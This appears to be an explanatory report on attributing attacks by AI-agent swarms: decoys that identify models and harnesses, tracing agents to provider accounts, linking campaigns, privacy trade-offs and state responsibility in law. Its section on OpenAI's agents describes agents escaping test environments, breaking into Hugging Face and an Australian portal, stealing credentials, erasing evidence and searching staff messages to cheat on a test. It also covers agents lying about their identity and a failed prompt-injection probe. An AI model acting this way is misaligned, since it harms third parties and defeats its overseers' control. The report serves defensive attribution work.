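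δ is an average, so it can be high even when the gate can't separate some pairs of models. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If a gate separated 100 of them perfectly and the other five not at all, δ would still be about 0.95. The researchers couldn't calculate δ exactly, because nobody knows all the answers a model might give. They estimated it by having another AI agent try to sort records of simulated attacks, and used the results to improve the decoys.

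In the main experiment, 15 models attacked the decoys in pursuit of seven kinds of goal, such as stealing data or gaining lasting access. On two decoys, the system identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy held when the researchers tested the system on a harness or a kind of goal left out of training.

Most of that accuracy came from agents giving their own names. Names alone identified the right model in 84 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the decoy, while writing alone did so in 36 to 54 per cent. But agents gave at least one false name in about a third of runs, often that of a retired model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one run, Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names and used its own only once. The researchers raised accuracy from 76 to 89 per cent by discarding common placeholders and taking the first plausible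 name that remained.

To get the model's true name, the request had to look like an ordinary part of the service. A request built into the service produced the true name in 14 of 15 runs. The researchers also tried a prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow somebody else's instructions. The injection told agents to report which model they were, but every agent recognised it as an injection, and it produced no true names in 30 runs.

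A second experiment tested the effect of an operator ordering six models to give a false name. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95 to 8 per cent, but the models' writing still identified them correctly in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 81 per cent without the order. The small difference suggests that an order to lie about its name has little effect on how a model writes. The 77 per cent figure is probably optimistic, however, because the test used a single kind of goal and writing was a much weaker guide in the main experiment.

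Ediga and Chattopadhyay's earlier study, Trace (2026), reported a higher figure. It identified the right model family in 98 per cent of sessions from the commands that agents ran on a decoy, according to *Say Shibboleth*. But Trace covered only seven families, with one model in each, and used a single hacking scenario for both training and testing. Its test included no close relatives such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were both among Pasquini's 15 models. The two results therefore don't show that commands are a better clue than writing.

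### Models outside the tested set

Attackers can use models that the researchers never tested. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies 14 models from how they browse a website, calls this the more realistic problem. The paper tests this case by training a system on all but one of the models and checking whether it labels the missing one "unknown".

Pasquini and colleagues left out harnesses and goals in this way, but not models. Defenders can add a new model to their system without retraining it, but until they do, the part that analyses writing will match the new model's text to the most similar model already in the system. If this analysis identifies known models correctly half the time, and 40 per cent of attacks come from unknown models, overall accuracy falls to 30 per cent, and defenders can't tell from the answers which are wrong.

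Declared names should work better, because a defender can read a name without having seen the model before. In a small trial on the public internet, one decoy identified an attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the experiments. The researchers knew which software each attacker was using in the laboratory, but defenders usually can't check what a real attacker is running.

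*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten agents and found that each had recognisable habits, but that similar models behaved more alike. So did distilled models, which developers train on another model's output. A system that identifies models by their behaviour might therefore mistake an unfamiliar model for a related one. The wrong answer could still help a defender prepare, but it might send an investigator to the wrong provider.

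The experiments also included few proprietary models, because the most capable ones refused the hacking tasks. The researchers could include Claude Opus 5 only because they belonged to an access programme for security work. The results are therefore weaker evidence about attacks like GTG-1002's, in which the hackers used a leading commercial model.

### Which harness is it running in?

A harness has less influence than the model on what an agent writes, so Pasquini and colleagues looked for mechanical differences between harnesses. For example, some harnesses hide parts of passwords before the model sees them. If an agent tries to log in with a partly hidden password, the defender has evidence that it uses one of these harnesses. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once.

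With a decoy built around these differences, the researchers identified the right harness in 92 per cent of runs. The figure was 87 per cent for both Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93 per cent for OpenCode and 96 per cent for Claude Code. The evidence was decisive in 44 per cent of runs, and the researchers identified the harness correctly in all of them. The other correct answers relied on weaker signs that could also have come from the model rather than the harness.

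The figure for Claude Code is hard to interpret because only Claude Opus 5 ran in it, so the figure may reflect the model's behavior as well as the harness's. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of web-browsing agents by running the same model in three open-source harnesses. Any difference between those three must come from something other than the model.

All four tested harnesses are general-purpose tools, while many attackers in 2026 used packages made for hacking, such as ARTEX and Cairn. The method could probably cover those too, because the researchers based their rules on the source code of about twenty harnesses, and the source code of ARTEX and Cairn is public.

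Ordinary logs can also contain signs of a hacking framework. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* traces an intrusion that used the CyberStrikeAI framework through Amazon's cloud logs. The intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four accounts. At one point the intruder made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. Many automated tools can work that fast, so speed alone doesn't identify the framework.

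### From the agent to the account

An investigator usually needs the provider's help to find the operator, because a victim who can see the intrusion still can't see which account was used. The provider can log what the model received and produced, with the time and the account. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service. But a provider sees only what the harness sends back to the model about the agent's actions on a victim's network.

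*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to an account. An authorised body, such as a police force, places distinctive content where the agent will read it, records the time, and asks providers to search their logs from around then. A provider that finds the content returns a ranked list of matching sessions, each of which belongs to an account.

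The simplest marker is an exact piece of text, such as an invented case number. When the software around the model passed the text on unchanged, the researchers recovered every marker they planted in conversations and hacking exercises. A long enough passage that only the agent had read would also work, so a victim might be able to use text from a stolen file. But many agents summarise text before the model sees it, which can accidentally remove an exact marker.

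To trace operators who might try to avoid it, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of broader features, such as a web page's subject, layout and tone. Each feature is common, but a particular combination is much rarer. In the tests below, they planted five features and counted a match when the provider's software found at least three or four of them.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found when the operator tried to evade tracing |
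|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9 per cent | 10.6 per cent | 93.9 to 96.2 per cent |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 19.2 to 83.1 per cent |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 71.4 to 92.9 per cent |

The last column gives a range because the simulated operators differed in how much they knew about the method. In a separate test with six features, evasion also reduced the share of hacking exercises that the agent solved from 39 to 17 per cent.

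Even a small false-match rate produces many false matches when a search covers many sessions. Suppose 10,000 sessions are active at the relevant time and one belongs to the attacker. At the error rate from the hacking exercises, the search would probably find the attacker's session but would also return about 360 others. A stricter rule in the conversation test cut the false-match rate to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 sessions in 10,000, but found only 79 per cent of the marked sessions.

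Repeating the search with new features would narrow the list. If the errors in each search were independent, a second search would leave about 13 innocent sessions and a third would probably leave none or one. But some sessions contain many common features and might match every time. The list therefore gives investigators leads to check, as Chocron and colleagues intend.

The hacking test was also small, with 15 exercises, one fairly small model and 150 unmarked sessions. The researchers searched their own data, not a commercial provider's logs. The marked sessions tended to be longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. In practice, investigators would also need to know which providers to ask. A decoy that identifies the model could help, although several companies may host the same open-weight model.

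### Linking separate attacks

Investigators can sometimes show that one attacker was behind several incidents without knowing who it was. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that runs several AI agents. An attacker sends harmful instructions to the company's coding agent, then to its customer-service agent and later to its data-analysis agent. Each agent's security software detects only a single odd request. A shared gateway for all the agents' traffic can compare the requests to assess whether they came from the same campaign.

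The researchers' system gives each pair of sessions a similarity score:

similarity = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of writing

They also measured timing but gave it no weight because it didn't improve the results. The system's AUC was 0.82, which means that a random pair of sessions from the same campaign had an 82 per cent chance of scoring higher than a random pair from different campaigns. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and tools that judge one session at a time did little better when the researchers adapted them to the task.

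The attacks were synthetic, and much of the success came from writing style. When Park and colleagues ran a harder test, in which one attacker used different styles and different attackers shared a style, the score fell to 0.60. Writing style alone scored 0.27, worse than guessing, because it matched the wrong attackers, while tool use alone scored 0.69. When the researchers ran agents in real frameworks, the full system scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

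This method would have to change before it could link a swarm's attacks on different companies. A thousand online shops don't share a gateway, so somebody would have to collect and compare their records. The system also analyses how the victim's agents respond, whereas investigators would have to analyse the attacker's agents. Two hackers using the same framework might then look like one. Park and colleagues recommend using their scores to choose which sessions an analyst should examine together, which is a sensible limit given the quality of the results.

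### What does an account reveal about its owner?

Identity checks could help a provider connect an account to a person. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a selfie, which are checked by Persona, an outside company. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* says the checks apply in a "small number of cases", such as when somebody wants to use certain capabilities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the ID must be a physical document, not a scan or photocopy.

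If a verified user runs an attack from their own account, the provider may be able to give the police a name. Identity checks can also discourage people who don't want to show their passport. But a check identifies only the person who opened the account, and a thief may be using it.

Stealing access to AI services is already common enough to have a name, "token jacking". Unit 42 warns that it can leave victims with millions of dollars in charges. OffSeq's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* summarises another Unit 42 case, in which agents broke into a company's network within ten hours and then used the company's own cloud AI services. In such a case the provider's records lead to the victim, but they may still be useful because they could show the attacker's instructions and the address the requests came from.

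When a reseller sells access to a model, the provider's records may identify only the reseller, so investigators also need the reseller's customer records. Britain's NCSC has found that attackers buy from illegal resellers, who are unlikely to cooperate. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRACE* (a different project from the Trace study) that resellers may also rebrand an agent or substitute a cheaper model, so the name on the service may be wrong.

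*AgentTrace* (2026) tests a way to identify the model behind an agent presented as running a different model. The tester has to give the agent instructions, so the method could help a reseller's customer or an investigator who buys the same service, but not a victim, who can't instruct the attacker's agent.

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run open-weight models on private hardware, because no provider has records of them. A decoy might still identify the model, but knowing the model would reveal little about the operator. Altered models, like those BOSSAI's operator used, would be outside the set that Pasquini and colleagues tested. In these cases, investigators have to rely on traditional clues such as servers, payments and mistakes.

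Some operators, including exploit_agent's, use both commercial and open-weight models, so a provider may have records of only part of an attack. Those records can still be enough to identify an account. Operators who can do without commercial models are the hardest to trace, and there will be more of them as open-weight models improve.

### The cost to other users' privacy

Tracing an attacker through an AI provider depends on logs of what every user typed, because nobody knows in advance which sessions will matter. Keeping these logs longer would help investigators with break-ins that victims discover months later, but it would also leave more private conversations for thieves, or a government with broad powers, to take.

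In the example with 10,000 sessions, about 360 of the people on the list were not involved in the attack. Chocron and colleagues propose keeping the search inside the provider, accepting requests only from authorised bodies, recording each request and having a person review the matches before anyone acts on them. These safeguards are necessary, but they depend on the provider and the authorities following the rules. Where exact markers work, they are better for privacy because they rarely match an uninvolved person's session.

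Linking campaigns by writing style has a similar problem, since the records used to recognize an attacker's writing also capture how ordinary users write. Park and colleagues advise companies to restrict access to these records, delete them quickly and compare them across customers only under clear rules.

Identity checks create a different kind of record. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona collects a map of the user's facial features, which counts as biometric data. Unlike a password, a face can't be changed if the data is stolen. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has warned about vendors holding so much sensitive identity data. Anthropic says it decides how the data is used and how long it is kept,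 and that Persona processes it on Anthropic's behalf.

Checking every user's identity would be hard to justify as a defence against skilled hackers. Millions of people would have to hand over identity documents, but a group running a model on its own hardware would not. The case is stronger for checking people who want a model's most powerful hacking abilities. Fewer people need those abilities, each misuse could do more harm, and attackers can't easily replace the models that offer them. Anthropic's checks are selective, but the company hasn't said what share of its users will face them.

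## What happened when the attacking agents belonged to an AI lab?

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Investigators who trace an attack to an account usually expect to find somebody who wanted it to happen, but nobody had told these agents to break in. During other training and evaluation tasks that year, OpenAI's agents reached an Australian government website and many other outside systems without the company's authorisation. They had escaped the restricted environments in which OpenAI ran them.

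These incidents are a useful test of attribution because the culprit eventually came forward, so the truth can be compared with what people believed at the time.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI knew

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, a few days after detecting it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an autonomous agent system drove the attack "end to end", apparently with a harness built for security research. The company didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. It named no culprit and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

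Hugging Face was right that agents had carried out the attack, but wrong about the model. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Both of Hugging Face's suggestions involved an outsider misusing a model, rather than a developer testing its own.

OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents either. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in its research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A new internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating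 the same agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
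| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | The public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the Australian agency concerned | The agency, when its staff read the email a day later |
| 23 September | Australia's prime minister described the Medicare incident, and researchers reported three more attempted hacks | The public |

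OpenAI (2026) said in its public statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity on its own network, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed the incident. The technical report supports this. If Hugging Face had asked on 16 July whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, OpenAI could honestly have said that it didn't know of any such attack. A sincere denial is therefore weak evidence when the operator isn't watching its agents closely.

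The case also affects two earlier disputes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) finds that no human directed the attack. It took place four months before Google announced exploit_agent. Because the agents found and used previously unknown flaws against a real company with its own security team, the attack challenges the NCSC's 2025 forecast more seriously than AISI's simulated network does, unless the forecast covered only attacks that somebody intended.

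### Why did Australia learn so late?

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the incident before the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises Australian emails and text messages showing that an agent had been asked to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

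OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It had recorded the case by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice warning about the Hugging Face incident. The agency evidently did not know that OpenAI's agent had got into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

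Some security researchers doubt that the agent hacked the portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a page that needed no login, so the agent might simply have followed those directions. However, OpenAI said in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions and had created a small test file on it. Services Australia's security team later confirmed a vulnerability. These statements suggest that the agent did more than read an open page, although neither side had released its activity logs when Martin wrote. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

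In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

### The evidence that linked the agents to OpenAI

The best evidence in the Hugging Face case came from comparing OpenAI's private records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after an intruder took them. This made a connection possible but didn't prove it, because several thieves can hold the same stolen credential. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

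An unrelated intruder would be very unlikely to match on all three. A forger might have planted the name of OpenAI's server at Hugging Face, but would also have had to plant matching activity inside OpenAI. Investigators had found the machine and the organisation behind it, but no person had the role that George has in Lin's example.

Identifying the model would have helped much less. OpenAI's customers also use GPT-5.6 Sol, so an analyst who recognised it would probably have suspected one of them. The research model would have been even harder to recognise, because only a few OpenAI staff had used it.

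Outside researchers had to rely on public traces. The test environments restricted what the agents could do online, so the agents used public websites as improvised infrastructure. Fetterman therefore considers the activity "fully traceable through public records". Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, used such records to reconstruct the work of about 700 agents.

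Von Arx and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents left notes for each other there and shared answers to their tasks. The researchers believe this was probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, so correctly attributing two incidents to OpenAI doesn't show that the incidents had the same cause.

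The wiki posts showed other people what to search for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the data to his own agent and had it look for similar traces, such as the agents' odd names. Within hours, he was sharing new sites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations and counts more than ten previously undisclosed sites, though the conduct on them "did not amount to hacking". But researcher Kenneth DeGraff told Fortune (2026) that some agents had collected access keys exposed on the open web and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site.

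On 23 September, the non-profit research lab Transluce reported three attempted hacks in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The report drew on the public records of a web security service that the agents used. The targets were the Australian health institute, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, which displays American government statistics. The records also showed agent activity going back to at least 6 March.

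The researchers linked "at least some" of this activity to swarms that others had already attributed to OpenAI. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that this included the activity involving the Australian institute and Data USA, but that the link was unclear for the New Mexico library. OpenAI later told Martin's publication that much of the reported activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. It had also contacted both American organisations, which makes the New Mexico link more plausible, though the company may only have been checking for one.

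OpenAI's partial confirmation matters because the public traces could mislead. Agents often gave false names in the honeypot experiments, so agents that say they are OpenAI's may not be. Searches based on known traces also tend to find more agents of the same kind, and agents from different companies can behave alike. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a case from October in which models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs. It also lists a series of newspaper searches that month, with the model and operator unknown.

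### Why would a hostile operator leave less evidence?

OpenAI's agents wrote their notes on public sites because they had few other places to put them. A hostile operator can give a swarm its own servers, where outsiders can't read the agents' messages or instructions. Fetterman notes that attackers' swarms mostly use purpose-built infrastructure, which removes some of the traces that made OpenAI's activity visible.

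He expects attackers' agents to show the same bursts of activity with pauses for reasoning, and to label themselves in ways that reveal how they divided the work. The Cloud Security Alliance lists other signs of an AI attacker, including many actions in parallel, repeated steps and invented entries in logs. These signs can help a defender recognise agents, but they appear whether the operator is a spy, a thief or a company running a test.

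A hostile operator also wouldn't help the victim. OpenAI searched its own records, contacted Hugging Face and admitted responsibility within two days of the alert on 19 July. Without that help, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server name and the storage account, but it would have had trouble telling whether OpenAI's agents had attacked it or a hacker had taken over OpenAI's server.

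### Accident as a third explanation

Analysts who find agents in a network now have to consider whether the agents got there by accident or were sent by a state or a criminal. The risk isn't confined to OpenAI. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that Anthropic has also admitted its models were behind security incidents. AISI ran 122 tests on seven models in July, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances. The attempts against real people and organisations failed, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026).

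The agents' behavior is a poor guide to which explanation is right. OpenAI's agents stole credentials, spread through Hugging Face's network and set up ways to keep control of its machines. Swarm traces found that they tried to erase evidence of their work, which analysts might easily take as proof of guilt. One agent called the credentials and server resources "LOOT".

A ransom demand would be much more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with a 60 per cent probability that a criminal is responsible, 30 per cent for a state and 10 per cent for an accident. Suppose also that criminals make a demand within a month in 70 per cent of cases. For each of the other two, the figure is 5 per cent, because a state might fake a demand and an outsider might exploit an accident. If a demand arrives within the month, the probability of a criminal rises to about 95 per cent.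 If none arrives, it falls to 32 per cent, while the probability of a state rises to 51 per cent and that of an accident to 17 per cent. A state is still three times as likely as an accident, because a demand is equally unlikely in both cases.

Resale of stolen data also suggests that the attacker was a criminal, but only if the analyst can connect the seller to the break-in. OpenAI's agents put some of Hugging Face's private data in public storage. Anyone who found it there could have sold it, and investigators might then have blamed the seller for the intrusion. Investigators can also take months to discover a resale, and the victim has to decide how to respond long before then.

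The choice of targets helps identify an attacker only when analysts consider what the attacker wanted from each one. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents probing sites that belonged to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and several states. A foreign intelligence service might choose very similar targets. But the researchers found no case of the agents obtaining non-public information, and a spy would have little reason to probe a website so aggressively for published statistics.

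At Hugging Face, the agents searched the staff's internal messages for information about the test they were taking and took private material from a hacking benchmark. This fits an attempt to cheat on the test, although a spy service building hacking agents might want the same files. The Russian group GTG-20006's attacks are easier to tell apart from an accident because the group kept targeting Ukrainian officials and drone suppliers. But repeated targeting is only limited evidence of a deliberate attack, since a lab may run the same test thousands of times and send its agents to the same places.

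The probability analysts initially assign to each explanation should depend on the victim. Hugging Face hosts datasets that AI companies use in tests, so an accident was more plausible there than at a business unrelated to AI. Analysts could also ask the main AI labs to search their records, which takes little effort compared with the harm of blaming the wrong party. The labs may be slow to answer, as OpenAI expected its wider review to take months.

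An admission that an attack was accidental also needs checking. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's account is credible because the company named the test, brought in outside reviewers and described events that Hugging Face could compare with its own logs. An intelligence service caught using agents could also claim that a test had gone wrong, but to be believed it would have to show investigators the agents' original instructions. It would probably refuse even if the claim were true.

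## What does uncertain attribution change for governments and the law?

A company can shut out an intruder without knowing who it is, but a government that wants to punish the intruder has to name somebody. The proof the government needs depends on the punishment.

| Response | Whom or what it has to identify | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic or isolating a system | The hostile activity | No fixed legal standard |
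| Sanctions | A person, company or agency | In the United States, "reason to believe" that the target meets the legal criteria |
| Prosecution | Usually a person | In the United States, probable cause for charges and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction |
| Countermeasures | A state that has broken international law | What a reasonable state would accept, though a reasonable mistake may still be unlawful |

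When one state wrongs another, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break international law, such as suspending a treaty obligation. The reasonableness standard comes from *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited centre in Estonia behind the manual, most of these experts thought that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law itself, even if it had good reason to suspect that country.

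The standards differ partly because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose that p is the probability that the suspect is responsible, b is the benefit of acting against the right party, and c is the cost of acting against the wrong one. Acting is worthwhile when:

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If blocking a malicious server does ten times as much good as blocking a legitimate one does harm, a probability of just over 9 per cent that the server is malicious is enough to justify blocking it. If punishing the wrong state would do four times as much harm as punishing the right one would do good, the probability that the state is responsible has to exceed 80 per cent. In the earlier example, the possibility of imitators cut the probability from 94 to 62 per cent, which would be too low to justify punishment.

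Even blocking an attack can harm bystanders. The six-hour credential thief attacked from the first victim's internet addresses, so anyone who blocked them would have cut off that victim too. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, consider an electricity network whose defences may have to isolate a substation within milliseconds, before anyone can approve it. Doing so could disrupt a neighbouring country's network. They recommend that people set limits on the software in advance, decide when it needs human approval, keep records for auditors and coordinate with neighbouring countries.

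### Hours to break in, months to accuse

Punishment usually comes long after the attack.

| Case | Intrusion | Public accusation or legal action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer | February 2018 | US charges against Russian officers, October 2020 | 32 months |
| Break-ins at US energy laboratories and health institutes | September 2024 | US seizure of the hackers' domains, August 2026 | 23 months |
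| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | Anthropic's report, November 2025 | 2 months |
| Taiwan's government | July 2026 | Public report by a security company, August 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| Binance | October 2026 | FBI statement, October 2026 | About 2 days |

Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes the American break-ins and the attack on Taiwan in *Dark models* (2026). In Taiwan, up to eight agents worked for four days, mapping 21 government systems, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream made the attack public in August. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that agents had broken in but didn't name a culprit.

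US intelligence sources had blamed Russia for the Olympic attack within weeks, so these gaps don't measure how long investigators needed. But even the FBI's quick statement on Binance came after the thieves had the money.

Slow attribution can limit what countermeasures achieve. Their legal purpose is to make the other state stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. A six-hour attack may be over before the victim's government knows who did it. The victim can still use countermeasures to seek reparation, but it normally has to demand reparation and offer to negotiate first. It also has to suspend the countermeasures if the wrongdoing has ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states.

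### When is a state responsible for a swarm?

The main rules come from the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles on state responsibility aren't a treaty, but courts and governments accept many of them as customary law, which binds states generally. For example, CCDCOE records that Brazil endorsed the attribution rules for cyber operations in 2021. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* covers similar rules, but it represents its experts' opinions, not the positions of governments.

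Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is legally attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Three hypothetical cases show where these conditions are hard to apply.

Suppose an intelligence service sends a swarm of AI agents to copy files from a foreign ministry. The agents then spread without orders to a hospital on the same network and shut down its computers.

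Article 4 makes the state responsible for what the agency does, because it covers all state organs. Article 7 extends this to cases where an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The Commission's commentary cites a case in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official position. Neither article mentions AI, but a state should be no less responsible when its agency deploys software than when it sends officers. Csernatoni and Pawlak likewise conclude that states remain responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, although autonomy makes the facts harder to prove.

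Whether the state broke an international obligation is less certain. The rule against intervening in another country's affairs covers only coercive acts, and an accidental shutdown may not count as one. The legality of copying files is even more disputed. According to the Tallinn Manual, peacetime spying doesn't in itself break international law, though the method might. France holds that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule that hacking can violate. Most of the known state-linked operations with agents were for espionage, so a victim could be certain who was responsible and still have a weak legal case for countermeasures.

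Suppose a ministry hires a company to copy a foreign phone operator's customer records. The company's swarm of AI agents does this, then exceeds its orders by breaking into an electricity supplier and causing a blackout.

Article 8 covers private people or groups who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Any one of the three is enough, so the state is responsible for the theft it ordered. Under the commentary, its responsibility for the blackout depends on whether the blackout was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The state has a weaker excuse if the agents went through the electricity supplier to reach the phone operator than if they attacked the supplier for no reason connected to the mission. If the state had effective control of the operation, it is responsible even if the company ignored some of its instructions.

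Courts have disagreed about how much control is necessary. In 1986, the International Court of Justice considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that money, equipment and general influence didn't make the United States responsible for all the rebels' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, an appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal held that "overall control" was enough, which includes helping to plan and supervise military operations but doesn't require control over each one. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with individual criminal guilt, not state responsibility.

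The Tallinn experts used the effective control test. The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations* lists financing, equipping and target selection among the factors they considered. With a swarm, target selection is hard to assess because the ministry might set only a goal and let the agents choose whom to attack. Neither court considered software that chooses its own targets, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether setting the goal amounts to control. It would be bad if a state could reduce its responsibility simply by supervising its contractors less.

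Agents could also make some cases easier to prove, because their instructions exist in writing. In Lin's example, nobody could show that Ivan's remark to Sergey over dinner was an order. If Sergey had copied a request from Ivan into an agent's harness, its files might show whether Ivan had given an order.

The group behind the break-ins at the American energy laboratories worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's security ministry and its army, according to Lee. That doesn't show that either client ordered a particular break-in. A senior FBI official has described China's hackers for hire as "out of control", but Herpig (2026), in *Not Out of Control*, argues that Beijing tolerates their loose behaviour because it allows more operations. If Herpig is right, Beijing could do more to restrain them, but under Article 8 that ability doesn't amount to directing what they did.

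**A criminal's swarm that a state tolerates.** Finally, suppose police know a local gang is using agents to extort foreign hospitals, but leave it alone because it doesn't attack anyone at home.

The attacks aren't attributable to the state under Article 4 or 8, because the gang isn't a state organ and has no orders from one. They would become attributable under Article 11 if the state acknowledged them and adopted them as its own. The state may still be responsible for its own failure to act, because Article 2 covers omissions as well as actions.

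Lawyers disagree about whether a state has a duty to stop hackers from operating on its territory. The Tallinn Manual includes a rule of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for operations that seriously harm another country. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept such a duty, while Britain and Israel doubt that it is yet a binding rule for cyber operations. Even if it is binding, a government can't reasonably be expected to stop a swarm that runs on a rented server for six hours. It has much less excuse if the gang behind the swarm continues for months after the victims' governments have complained.

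A victim's government can respond without first winning this legal argument. It can expel diplomats or end voluntary cooperation, since these steps are lawful either way. It can also charge or sanction the gang without proving that the state was involved.

### Does uncertainty weaken deterrence?

Deterrence by punishment depends on attackers expecting the victim to identify and punish them. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that agents weaken this deterrence because they can produce misleading signals and because thousands of them may act for one operator. They also expect that contractors could be among the first to use offensive agents, which would help governments deny involvement. They see a growing risk of escalation and of harm to bystanders as some states use hacking more assertively.

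Lee is more concerned about whether investigators can see the attackers. They lose a valuable source of information when attackers use Chinese models, because the companies behind those models don't report criminal misuse as Anthropic and OpenAI do. GTG-1002's attacks ran on a monitored platform, and Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) warns that attacks run elsewhere may go undetected. Lee cites the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. The finding compares attacks before and after that change, so other causes may explain part of the increase.

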